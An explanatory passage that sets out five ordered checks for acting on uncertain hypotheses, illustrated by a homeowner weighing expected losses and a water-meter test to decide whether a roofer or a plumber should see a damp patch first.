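These checks are listed in a convenient order, since each uses the results of the ones before. Suppose that before the roofer's visit, Nadia has to decide whom to call about the damp patch.

1. **Partition.** Group together the hypotheses that make no difference to the decision. A roofer can repair both a tile and a gutter, so Nadia's hypotheses become "the roof" (0.55), "the pipe" (0.30) and "condensation" (0.15).

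2. **Peak mass.** Find the probability of the best hypothesis after grouping. Here m = 0.55, so if she treats the roof as the cause, she could be wrong about the probability of something else by as much as 0.45. If m were 0.999, she could rely on it for most purposes, but she should still check the stakes.

3. **Runner-up's verdict.** See what the second most probable hypothesis recommends, then continue down the list. If every hypothesis recommends the same act, she can go ahead however low m is. For Nadia they differ, because a leaking pipe calls for a plumber.

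4. **Stakes.** Multiply the loss from each possible mistake by its probability. If Nadia calls a roofer and the pipe is leaking, the delay will cause £2,000 of damage, an expected loss of 0.30 × £2,000 = £600. If she calls a plumber and the problem is the roof, the delay will cause £200 of damage, an expected loss of 0.55 × £200 = £110. With similar call-out fees, she should call the plumber first, even though the roof is more probable. She should also include any hypothesis far down the list that would be disastrous to ignore.

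5. **Available tests.** Look for an observation that could change the decision and costs less than it is likely to save. Nadia can turn off every tap and watch the water meter. If the dial moves, she calls the plumber. If it doesn't, and the meter is sensitive enough to show a small leak, the probability of a roof problem rises to 0.55/0.70, or 0.79, and she calls the roofer. Without a meter, she should call the plumber and make a note of the other causes, so that she knows where to look next if the pipes are dry.
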